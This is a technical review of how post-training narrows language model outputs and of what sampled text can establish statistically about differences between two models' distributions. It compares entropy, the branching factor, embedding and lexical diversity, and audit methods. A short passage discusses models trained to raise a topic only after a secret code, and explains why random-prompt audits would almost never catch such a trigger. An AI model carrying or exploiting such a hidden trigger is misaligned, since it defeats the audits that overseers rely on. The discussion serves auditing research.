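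In 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated the test with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the model did not collapse to 97. The base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models' across four prompts, two from the original post and two that imitated a Python session and a command line. The task in all four was to produce a random integer, so the results are weak evidence about stories or advice.

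The reply first used davinci as the base model and found a prompt on which davinci had by far the lowest entropy of the three models. Readers pointed out that both tuned models came from a different base, code-davinci-002. With that model included, the prompt was no longer a clear case of the base model having the lowest entropy. The revised reply gives another prompt on which code-davinci-002 has the lowest entropy, but the comparison is weak because text-davinci-002 apparently did not answer that prompt with an integer.

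The missing integers also affect the error bars. OpenAI's interface returned only the top probabilities, so the upper end of each error bar in the reply is the highest entropy possible if the model gave equal probability to all tokens other than the integers from 0 to 100. When a model often answers with something other than an integer, more probability is unaccounted for and the entropy is less certain.

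Another of the original examples was a mock forum post about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had said that a chatbot was sentient. In text-davinci-002's completions, the narrator tended to leave the conversation, which janus had treated as an unlikely ending. The reply gave davinci the same opening at temperature 0.3, and the narrator left in six of ten completions. An ending that looks peculiar to a tuned model may be common in other models too. But with ten completions, the 95% interval for that rate is about 26% to 88%, and the low temperature would have made any common ending more common.

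The reply also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that RLHF narrows outputs more than fine-tuning does. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, and a small divergence limits the change in entropy. The limit can be loose, as the reply concedes. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows a total variation T of up to √(0.02/2) = 0.1. With K options, the entropy can then change by at most

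T ln(K − 1) − T ln T − (1 − T) ln(1 − T),

which is 0.79 nats for K = 101. The penalty also does nothing to restore variety that an earlier round of fine-tuning removed, if the penalty refers to the model as it stood after that round. The reply itself notes that OpenAI's later report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF on some tasks.

### Varied wording around one ending

A reader of the reply objected that next-token entropy can stay high even when every response reaches the same outcome, and later studies have largely confirmed this. The reader cited a model, described by the researcher Paul Christiano, whose stories all ended in a wedding party. The model might have many ways to continue at each token, so a graph of token entropy would not reveal the repeated ending.

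A standard identity makes the point exact. Let Y be the response and Z a label that the response determines, such as how the story ends. Then

H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z),

where H(Y|Z) is the average entropy of the wording among responses with the same label. Suppose one model has four equally likely wordings at each of 20 places in a story and always ends with a wedding. Its entropy is 20 ln 4 = 27.7 nats, all of it in the wording. Another model has two wordings at each place and eight equally likely endings, which gives 20 ln 2 + ln 8 = 15.9 nats. By total entropy the wedding model is much more varied, but anyone who read ten stories from each would say the opposite.

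The reader suggested measuring entropy over longer sequences or comparing embeddings of whole samples. The person who replied had already tried OpenAI's embeddings and given up, because completions that seemed similar had embeddings that were far apart. It is hard to tell whether such distances are large without knowing how far apart paraphrases usually are. The reader also found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than text-davinci-002 when writing poems, the reverse of the result on random integers. Both observations could be true, since picking an integer is a single choice, while poems resemble each other in form and mood.

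### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues measure entropy over whole responses and convert it to a number of options per token. If H is the entropy of responses of N tokens, the branching factor is

B = exp(H/N).

An entropy of 69.3 nats over 100 tokens gives B = 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step. The name comes from picturing generation as a tree. A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has Bᴺ endpoints, and B is the value that makes Bᴺ equal exp(H), the effective number of responses.

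To estimate the branching factor, they sampled 50 responses per prompt at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9. For short responses, they averaged the next-token entropy over every position. For long ones, they averaged −ln p over the sampled tokens, which approaches the same value as the response gets longer. Both methods need the model's probabilities, so the branching factor can't be measured with text-only access. The long-response method would work with a service that returns the log-probability of each sampled token and allows sampling at T = 1 without truncation.

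The main experiments compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). The tasks included exam questions, news writing, stories, text with banned words and continuations of random characters. Tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower overall, and sometimes ten times lower at the start of responses, at 1.2 compared with about 12 for base models.

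Even a branching factor of 1.2 allows a lot of varied text. Over 100 tokens, it corresponds to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, effective responses. These might all give the same advice in different words, because the branching factor combines the entropy of wording with the entropy of meaning.

The size of the fall also depends on the settings. A separate test used science and technology questions with worked examples in the prompt, sampled at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.9. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a branching factor of 1.31 as a base model and 1.28 after tuning, because the low temperature had already narrowed both models' outputs. The tuned model's answers were still more consistent. The accuracy of its single sampled answers had a standard deviation of 16.4 points, compared with 27.8 for the base model. A small difference per token can occur alongside a larger one in final answers,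 especially when most tokens belong to reasoning steps and only one gives the answer.

The tuned models received their chat templates in the main experiments, so the reported fall includes any effect of the template. *The Price of Format* found that templates alone can reduce variety.

### Why longer responses score lower

The branching factor usually falls as a response goes on, in both base and tuned models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random characters with no topic. Yang and colleagues tested the cause by replacing the opening of a response with random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again. The fall therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own earlier text, and unexpected text can briefly reverse it.

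When entropy falls over the course of a response, the response's average entropy depends on its length. Suppose two models have identical entropies at each position, 1.0 nat for the first 50 tokens and 0.2 nats after that. Responses of 100 tokens average 0.6 nats, a branching factor of 1.82. Responses of 400 tokens average 0.3 nats, a branching factor of 1.35. If the tuned model writes longer answers, its average will fall even if its entropy at each position is unchanged. Comparing the models at matched positions avoids this. Yang and colleagues did so for reasoning models and ordinary tuned models on exam questions, and the reasoning models had lower branching factors at every length.

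Another experiment tested whether a few words from a tuned model could narrow a base model's output. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model wrote most of each response, but whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the 8-billion-parameter tuned model supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped. Yang and colleagues infer that the base model already contained narrow continuations and that tuning mainly steers it towards them with openings such as "Sure". The experiment shows that such words can narrow the output, but not how much of the narrowing in real tuned models happens this way, since tuning also changes the probabilities that follow a given opening.

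### Olmo 3: narrower meaning, wider vocabulary

Karouzos and colleagues applied several measures to the same responses, so differences in models or prompts can't explain why the measures disagree. They computed lexical diversity for all 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, in addition to embedding diversity, which is the average distance between the 16 responses to a prompt. Lexical diversity is the number of distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the 16 responses, divided by the number expected if the same number of tokens were drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary.

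The table gives both scores for the base model and the two finished tuned models, Think and Instruct. The averages cover all 15 tasks.

| Task | Embedding: base | Think | Instruct | Lexical: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| PRISM (contested values) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
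| HumanEval (programming) | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Embedding diversity fell by about two thirds while lexical diversity rose by more than a third. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied words to express nearly the same content. This is the pattern we would expect from the wedding-party objection, but lexical diversity fell in both finished models on five tasks, including the math and programming tasks in the table.

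Some of the rise in lexical diversity may come from flaws in the base model's text. Because the lexical score counts all the sequences in the set, a response that repeats one sentence for a page lowers it, even if the other 15 responses are completely different. Base models often repeat themselves like this at low temperatures, as davinci did in several of the Lemoine completions. At the base model's recommended settings, its average lexical score was 0.51 instead of 0.42, which removes over half of the apparent rise. Its embedding diversity also went up, so using these settings would make the fall in semantic diversity slightly larger.

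The Vendi score, which converts the similarities among embeddings into an effective number of different responses, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. It uses the same embeddings, so it does not independently confirm the fall in diversity. A classifier of logical relations showed far smaller changes for stories than the embeddings did. Its score is 0 when responses imply each other, 1 when they are unrelated and higher when they contradict each other. Stories scored 1.16 for the base model, 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct. On math the score fell more, from 1.08 to 0.70 for Think on GSM8K. This measure and the embeddings need not agree, because two stories about different sisters can contradict each other in every sentence and still have the same plot.

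Think normally reasons before it answers, which might make its answers more uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues filled in an empty reasoning block so that Think had to answer directly. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. Their scores support this for math, where diversity on GSM8K stayed at about 0.05. But diversity rose sharply on all three summarisation tasks. On TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, beating the reference summaries 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so some of the regained diversity may come from poor summaries.

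### Removing wrong answers or narrowing the right ones

A model can become less varied simply by making fewer mistakes. Let c be the share of correct responses. If two responses are drawn at random, their average distance is

c²·D(correct) + 2c(1 − c)·D(mixed) + (1 − c)²·D(wrong),

where D(mixed) is the distance between a correct response and a wrong one. Suppose these distances are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30 for the three kinds of pair. With half the responses correct, the average is 0.225. If tuning raises c to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the average falls to 0.129. Diversity has dropped by 43%, although the correct answers are as varied as before.

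Karouzos and colleagues therefore recomputed embedding diversity on correct responses alone, for six tasks whose answers a program can check. The table uses their scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column shows the fall in diversity among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses only | Share of the fall that remains |
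|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report how much of the fall in diversity remains when wrong answers are left out: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for math, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. Their MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the scores, which for Instruct show 38% of the fall disappearing and 62% remaining. Whichever MBPP figure is right, the narrowing on IFEval is mostly real, while on HumanEval it mostly reflects the loss of wrong programs.

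The HumanEval result is based on little evidence, because the base model rarely solved those problems. The paper gives its accuracy as 18% by one count and 1.6% by another. The comparison also has a selection problem, because distances among correct responses exist only for prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice, and the base model does this mainly on easy prompts. For example, if correct answers are 0.05 apart on an easy prompt and 0.25 apart on a hard one for both models, the base model might qualify only on the easy prompt and score 0.05, while the tuned model qualifies on both and averages 0.15. Tuning would then seem to have increased variety even though it changed nothing. Restricting the comparison to prompts on which both models qualify would fix this.

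Variety among responses also determines how much repeated sampling helps. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but Think's only from about 93% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. On MATH-Algebra, Think without its reasoning and a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model both scored about 49%. The second model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

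### Counting kinds of story

Stories have no correct answer to filter by, but a judge can label them. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write stories that began with "Once upon a time". A separate judge model then gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, such as location, genre, main character's name and narrative structure. The diversity score is the entropy of each attribute's labels, averaged over the attributes. It measures H(Z) in the identity above and leaves out the wording.

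Suppose that of ten base-model stories, three are set in a forest, two in a village, two in a castle, and one each at sea, in a city and on a farm. The plug-in entropy of location is 1.70 nats. If eight of the tuned model's ten stories are set in a village and two in a forest, the entropy is 0.50 nats. Differences in how the stories describe the village don't affect the entropy.

The experiment used base and tuned pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, base models wrote more varied stories and tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap between them widened. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, did not close the gap, though asking for several stories did remove the decline with size for Llama. A result from a 7-billion-parameter pair like Olmo 3 may therefore understate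 how much post-training reduces variety in a larger model.

The judge can inflate the score by labelling similar settings differently, such as calling one a village and another a hamlet. Small samples also miss more of the possible names than of the possible genres. Finally, averaging over attributes ignores how they combine. If a model has two locations and two genres, each equally likely, the average entropy is ln 2 whether it writes all four combinations or only two.

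Springer and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to narrow fine-tuning data. In their training runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more examples. To test this explanation, they trained models to write labels for the content before the text itself, then kept fine-tuning from changing how the models predicted those labels. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap with its base. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning narrows the choice of content, and that a model can learn to respond like an assistant without most of that loss.

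### Several answers in one response

All these measures compare one response with another. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that these comparisons can miss variety within a response. Asked what to do about a cold, a base model might recommend a painkiller in one sample and rest in another, while a tuned model lists both every time. The tuned model's responses are more alike, but each gives the user more information.

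One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version, drawing five responses to each question from each model. On 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics, most base responses took one side, while most chat responses presented both. If, for example, the base model answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, and the chat model presents both sides all five times, the entropy of the stance falls from 0.67 nats to zero, even though every chat response contains both positions.

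To see whether tuning had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues looked for content in base responses that was missing from the chat model's response. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat response covered each base response, and how helpful the base response was. The poorly covered base responses were usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that most of the diversity was lost through quality control and through merging several answers into one.

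That conclusion fits the requests for information that the study tested. It doesn't carry over well to stories, since a model cannot combine ten plots into one story as it can combine ten remedies into one list. The ratings also came from a tuned model, which may undervalue content that does not look like an assistant's. The Olmo 3 study could check IFEval responses with a program, and most of the narrowing there remained after the failed responses were removed.

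Lake and colleagues also seem to contradict the Olmo 3 study, which found higher lexical diversity after tuning on most tasks. Lake and colleagues found that tuned responses shared more words with each other. They measured the similarity of two responses as the number of word stems found in both, divided by the number found in either. After tuning, similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on 50 open-ended questions.

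The two scores treat length and repetition differently. Looping lowers a base model's variety in the Olmo 3 score but not in the overlap score, which ignores how often a word occurs within a response. Longer responses also overlap more. If each of many stems appears in a response independently with probability p, the expected similarity is about p/(2 − p). Doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6, as a longer answer might, raises it from 0.18 to 0.43. On the controversial questions, responses averaged 37 words for the base model and 412 for the chat model. Length can't fully explain the differences in similarity, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses averaged only 98 words and had a similarity of 0.45, the highest in the study.

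### Frequencies of linguistic features

A 2026 comparison of 17 models used another unit, the frequencies of 24 linguistic features such as punctuation and discourse structure. It found that tuned models depart strongly from baseline frequencies, but that matched base and tuned models do not differ significantly (p-values above 0.25). This is compatible with the findings on meaning, because two models can use semicolons equally often and still differ in how many distinct plots they write.

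The comparison may also have been too small to detect a difference. Seventeen models make at most eight separate pairs. If each pair counts as one observation, a paired test at the 5% level would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 23% of the time.

### Which training stage narrows the outputs

The original dispute was whether RLHF or fine-tuning causes the narrowing, and in later studies the answer differs by model. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding diversity after each post-training stage. The preference training was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The table gives changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

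| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's diversity loss came in fine-tuning, while over a third of Instruct's came in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having little diversity left when it entered DPO. That explains only part of the difference, because Think also lost a smaller share of its remaining diversity in DPO, about a tenth compared with over a third for Instruct.

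The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity but improved much less on most tasks. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 93% for Think and 56% for the base model. Their high diversity therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning would preserve diversity while making a model as accurate as Think.

The branching factor gives another ranking. Yang and colleagues measured it on stories for an earlier family, OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered it more than fine-tuning did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In models from a separate open project, fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and then either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that kept collecting new preferences on the model's own outputs avoided part of that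 loss.

So fine-tuning causes the largest fall in most of these cases, but a stage's name doesn't reliably predict its effect, and the data may matter more. Think's fine-tuning examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider set of sources, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the two-teacher data caused Think's steeper loss. Their comparison can't settle this, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and its examples also differed in format and subject. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, using answers from two teachers for one copy and from many for the other.

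## What samples can and cannot establish about the underlying distribution

Two measurements of the same pair of models can point in opposite directions, as they did for Olmo 3, without either being wrong. What matters is what each number implies about the two output distributions. For proxies computed from sampled text, the argument has four steps:

1. The measurer computes the proxy from the models' responses and treats both models' responses in the same way.
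2. Processing responses in the same way can't make their sources easier to tell apart.
3. So if a difference remains after processing and is too large to be sampling error, the output distributions differ by at least that much.
4. Processing can hide a difference completely, so a small measured difference sets no maximum.

### The data-processing inequality

The claim that processing can't increase a difference is called the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state it for a family of divergences that includes KL divergence and total variation. If X is anything computed from a response, such as its length or a classifier's label, then

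D(P_X, Q_X) ≤ D(P, Q),

where P_X and Q_X are the distributions of X under the two models.

Suppose the probabilities of four responses go from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), as in the earlier four-token example, where total variation was 0.4 and the KL divergence was 0.46 nats. If a program puts the first two responses in one category and the last two in another, the probabilities become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Total variation is still 0.4, but the KL divergence falls to 0.34 nats. If the program instead groups the first response with the last and the middle two together, both models have probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and both measures fall to zero.

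The inequality also applies to average scores. If a program scores responses for rudeness from 0 to 1, and the averages are 0.2 for the base model and 0.5 for the tuned one, total variation is at least 0.3. To see why, suppose we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each response and call the response rude if the number is below its score. The base model is then rude 20% of the time and the tuned model 50%. The random numbers have the same distribution for both models, so they don't add to the difference. For the same reason, the inequality holds for judge models and paraphrasers whose results vary from run to run.

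The bound applies to the distributions the measurer sampled, so it includes the effect of any mismatch in settings. It doesn't show which part of the training caused the change; a placebo control is used for that.

### From total variation to KL divergence

Pinsker's inequality converts a minimum for total variation into a minimum for KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 · TV(P, Q)².

A classifier with 85% accuracy on balanced data implies a total variation distance of at least 0.70, so the KL divergence is at least 2 × 0.70² = 0.98 nats. This bound applies to the KL divergence in either direction, because total variation is symmetric. With 1,000 held-out responses, the lower end of the 95% interval for total variation was about 0.66, which corresponds to a KL divergence of at least 0.87 nats.

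Total variation can't exceed 1, so Pinsker's inequality never gives a minimum above 2 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists an alternative for large differences, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which rearranges to

KL(P‖Q) ≥ −ln(1 − TV²).

At a total variation of 0.70 this gives only 0.67 nats, but at 0.94 it gives 2.15, compared with 1.77 from Pinsker's inequality.

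Using both rates, not just the gap between them, gives a better lower bound than either formula. Suppose the classifier labels 15% of base responses and 85% of tuned responses "tuned". The KL divergence between these yes-or-no distributions is 1.21 nats, and by the data-processing inequality the KL divergence between the full response distributions is at least that large. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), this direct calculation is always at least as tight as Pinsker's inequality, and much tighter for small probabilities. For example, if refusals rise from 2% to 12%, Pinsker's inequality gives 0.02 nats, while the direct calculation gives 0.07 from base to tuned and 0.12 from tuned to base. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also show that rates averaged over prompts give a valid lower bound on the average KL divergence across those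 prompts.

Samples alone can't establish a large lower bound on KL divergence, however different the models are. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no reliable lower bound computed from N samples can exceed ln N. The proof uses a modified base model that draws each response from the tuned model with probability 1/N and otherwise from the real base model. There is about a 37% chance that N samples from it include none from the tuned model, in which case they look just like samples from the real base model. A reliable lower bound must therefore hold for the modified model too. No response is more than N times as likely under the tuned model as under the modified one, so the KL divergence from tuned to modified, and therefore the bound, is at most ln N.

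The proof assumes that the measurer knows one distribution completely. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) extends the result to the case where the measurer has only samples from both. With 1,000 responses from each model, the largest KL divergence that can be confirmed is 6.9 nats. If a response consists of 100 independent choices that each contribute 0.511 nats, its KL divergence is 51.1 nats, and confirming that would take about 10²² responses. Total variation has no comparable limit, so it is the better quantity to measure from text alone.

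### Which proxies give a minimum

The difference in how often two models show a behaviour is a lower bound on the total variation distance between their output distributions, provided the measurer chose the behaviour before looking at the data. The same is true of the difference in their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The plug-in estimate of total variation is not a safe lower bound, because sampling noise usually makes it positive even when the model hasn't changed.

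With a kernel that scores similarity from 0 to 1, such as the position kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is at most twice the squared total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in nats is at least twice the squared total variation, so it is also at least the MMD. The MMD of 0.03 that Gao and colleagues found for Perplexity's Llama 3 8B therefore implies an average KL divergence of at least 0.03 nats per response, apart from sampling error, though the true figure could be far higher.

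The raw cosine distance between two models' responses gives a lower bound on how much their output distributions differ only after the measurer removes the spread within each model's responses and converts the result to embedding displacement. The earlier displacement of 0.40, which implied a total variation distance of at least 0.20, also implies a KL divergence of at least 0.08 nats. Knowing where a result falls in the paraphrase range helps to interpret it but doesn't raise these lower bounds.

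Converting a difference in entropy into a minimum total variation distance requires knowing the number of possible outputs. Suppose entropy falls by 1.61 nats, as it does when a model goes from ten equally likely tokens to two. The distance must be at least 0.23 if 101 tokens are possible, and at least 0.11 if 100,000 are possible. In the ten-to-two example, the actual distance is 0.80 if the two remaining tokens were among the original ten. When entropy doesn't change, as when two tokens swap probabilities, this method gives a minimum of zero.

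### Why a small difference sets no maximum

A small difference in a proxy may mean that the models are similar or that the proxy does not measure how they differ. Comparing raw text avoids losing information in processing, but there are too many possible responses for the samples to cover. For example, if the base model chooses uniformly among a million responses and the tuned model chooses uniformly among half of them, the total variation distance between the models is 0.5. But 100 responses from each model will probably contain no repeats, so comparing exact responses would not reveal this difference.

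Samples can put a useful upper limit on the total variation between two models' outputs only when the question has a short, known list of answers. If both models can answer only "Yes" or "No", and the 95% interval for the difference in their "Yes" rates runs from −0.02 to 0.06, total variation for that question is at most 0.06 with the same confidence. Top-k lists also give an upper limit at a single position, because they limit the total probability of the unlisted tokens. Neither limit applies to other prompts or positions.

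Even knowing the total variation distance between two models' output distributions doesn't put an upper bound on their KL divergence. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) gives an upper bound, but only if the ratio of the two models' probabilities stays between known limits for every response. Samples can't confirm those limits, because some responses may be too rare to be sampled.

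### Rare outputs

Suppose post-training introduces a response with probability 0.001 that the base model never gives, and reduces every other probability in proportion. Total variation is 0.001. The KL divergence from base to tuned is also about 0.001 nats, but from tuned to base it is infinite.

If the tuned model gives a particular response once in 1,000 samples on average, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. It takes about 3,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%. One appearance would prove that the tuned model can give the response, but not that the base model is less likely to. If both models were equally likely to give it and were sampled equally often, the chance that five appearances all came from the tuned model would be 1/32, or about 3%. Getting five appearances takes 5,000 samples from the tuned model on average, plus the same number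 from the base model for comparison.

The KL divergence from tuned to base is infinite only if the base probability is exactly zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so an exact zero normally comes from truncation. If the base probability were one in a million, the divergence would be only 0.006 nats. Ruling out base probabilities above one in a million would take about three million base responses without an occurrence, and even that wouldn't show that the probability is zero, so samples can't distinguish a finite divergence from an infinite one.

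That figure comes from the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n independent samples, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. The limit is the probability p at which seeing no occurrences has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an event doesn't occur in n samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% after 100 samples and 0.1% after 3,000. At 0.1%, a service that answers a million requests a day would produce the event about 1,000 times a day. If neither model produces the event in n samples, the same confidence level limits the difference between their probabilities to about 3/n. The measurer has to name the event in advance, but it can be a broad category, such as "any response that recommends an overdose", if a scorer can recognise it. The rule doesn't limit the total probability of all the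 responses that failed to appear.

### Behaviour on untested prompts

Sampling more responses to the same prompts can't reveal a behaviour that occurs only on other prompts. Suppose a tuned model misbehaves every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Someone who can make 3,000 requests could draw 50 prompts at random and sample each 60 times. The chance of including an affected prompt is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, and it would be the same with 60,000 responses per prompt. Drawing 3,000 different prompts and sampling each once raises the chance to 95%.

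If 50 prompts with 60 responses each show no misbehaviour, the rule of three should use the number of prompts, which puts the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate at 3/50, or 6%, rather than 3/3,000. Even this limit assumes that the measurer drew the prompts at random from the population of interest. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, models brought up a topic only after a secret code, and almost no random sample of ordinary prompts would contain that code.

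The choice of prompts can change an audit's result even without a hidden trigger. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Fireworks AI's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming problems and chat instructions. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B passed on Wikipedia and programming but failed on chat instructions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the programming and chat prompts require more knowledge and are more sensitive to changes such as lower numerical precision. Response length could also explain the difference, because the Wikipedia completions had at most 50 tokens and the others up to 250.

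Fine-tuning tends to leave traces in a model's outputs even on prompts unrelated to the training data, as the earlier result for a model trained on code suggests, so a large training run would probably affect outputs on at least some of the tested prompts. But a small change on those prompts doesn't show how large the change is on others.

### Is a user's own set of prompts enough?

A company that uses a model to answer support questions may not care about prompts its customers will never send. Gao and colleagues' test accommodates this by comparing two models only on prompts the user chooses. They argue that users should ideally audit services on their own tasks, since standard benchmarks may be quite different from those tasks.

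The reply is sound if several assumptions hold:

- The tested prompts are a random sample of the prompts the company will receive, not a selection of typical ones.
- The mix of prompts stays the same after testing.
- The provider serves the same model with the same settings, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- The measurement covers the behaviour the company cares about.
- An average is what matters, so that no single rare failure would outweigh thousands of good answers.

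The weakest assumption is often that the mix of future prompts will match the tested one. If the two mixes differ by a total variation distance of τ, the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most τ. Suppose a model fails on none of 3,000 random prompts, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 0.1%. If 5% of future prompts are of a new kind, the failure rate could be as high as about 5.1%.

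A company with a large log of past requests and a stable product can reasonably rely on its own prompts to measure the change. This approach is much harder to justify for a public evaluator, whose readers all use the model differently, and it fails when attackers choose the prompts. In each case, the result describes the models only on a particular population of prompts, so it can miss other changes from post-training.

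### Searching beyond a fixed set of prompts

Some researchers look for differences without writing the test prompts themselves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, search the space of token sequences that a model considers fairly likely. They score each sequence by its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for likelier text. The method has four steps:

1. Start from random tokens and change them repeatedly to find sequences whose NLL under the first model is within a chosen range.
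2. Reweight the results so that every sequence in the range counts equally, because the search finds the likeliest ones too often.
3. Compute the second model's NLL for the same sequences and record the differences.
4. Repeat with the models swapped, and put the two sets of counts on one scale using the sequences that both models place in the range.

To check the method, Liu and colleagues trained two small models on sequences of eight digits. There are only 100 million such sequences, so they could compute the exact proportions, and the estimates were close. They then compared pairs of pretrained models, including Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B on sequences of 25 tokens. About 99% of the sequences found with either model were less likely under the other. This is partly a selection effect, since choosing sequences that are likely under one model also selects for that model's peculiarities.

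*Model-diff* requires the probability of any chosen sequence under both models, so in practice it needs the weights or a service that scores text supplied by the user. Top-k lists for generated text aren't enough, because they may omit tokens in the chosen sequence. The method counts every sequence in the range equally, however rarely the model would write it, so it doesn't measure the difference a user would ask about. Some of the sequences it found are strings of repeated words. The experiments didn't compare a base model with its tuned version. A secret trigger also need not be in text to which either model assigns high probability.

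In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) instead used existing text, about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and academic papers. They computed the probability of each word under two models, then used a second program to find groups of similar words in context that one model predicted better. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per word, rose from 9.9 to 13.9 after post-training, an increase of 0.34 nats per word in average NLL. This increase measures the change in how well the models predict this collection, not the divergence between their own outputs. The tuned models were better at predicting some features of dialogue, which the average does not show. The method also needs word probabilities from both models and covers only contexts that occur in the collection.

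### Comparing the proxies

The last column of the table describes a pair of models that would mislead someone who relied on that proxy alone.

| Proxy | Access | What it supports | What it cannot show | A pair that fools it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | Repeated samples | Narrowing or widening at one position | Which tokens gained or lost probability | One says "Yes" 90% of the time, the other "No" 90% of the time |
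| Overlap of top-k lists | Lists from both models | Whether the same tokens remain likely | How far their probabilities moved | (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) on the same two tokens |
| Logprob tracking | Lists | Whether the served model changed | How much users would notice | Two versions one fine-tuning step apart, which look different but behave alike |
| Rate of a chosen behaviour | Text and a scorer | A minimum for total variation, and an interval for the change in that behaviour | Any other change | Equal refusal rates but opposite advice |
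| Classifier accuracy | Text | A minimum for total variation | A maximum, or a loss of variety across repeated responses | One model under greedy decoding and under ordinary sampling |
| MMD with the position kernel | Text | A difference in how often tokens appear at each position | How tokens combine | "Red car" or "blue boat", against "red boat" or "blue car" |
| Within-model spread | Text and an embedder | A change in variety | Whether the content moved | One always recommends rest, the other always a painkiller |
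| Displacement against paraphrases | Text, an embedder and a paraphraser | Movement of the average response beyond rewording | Small edits that reverse the meaning | "Safe with alcohol" and "not safe with alcohol" |

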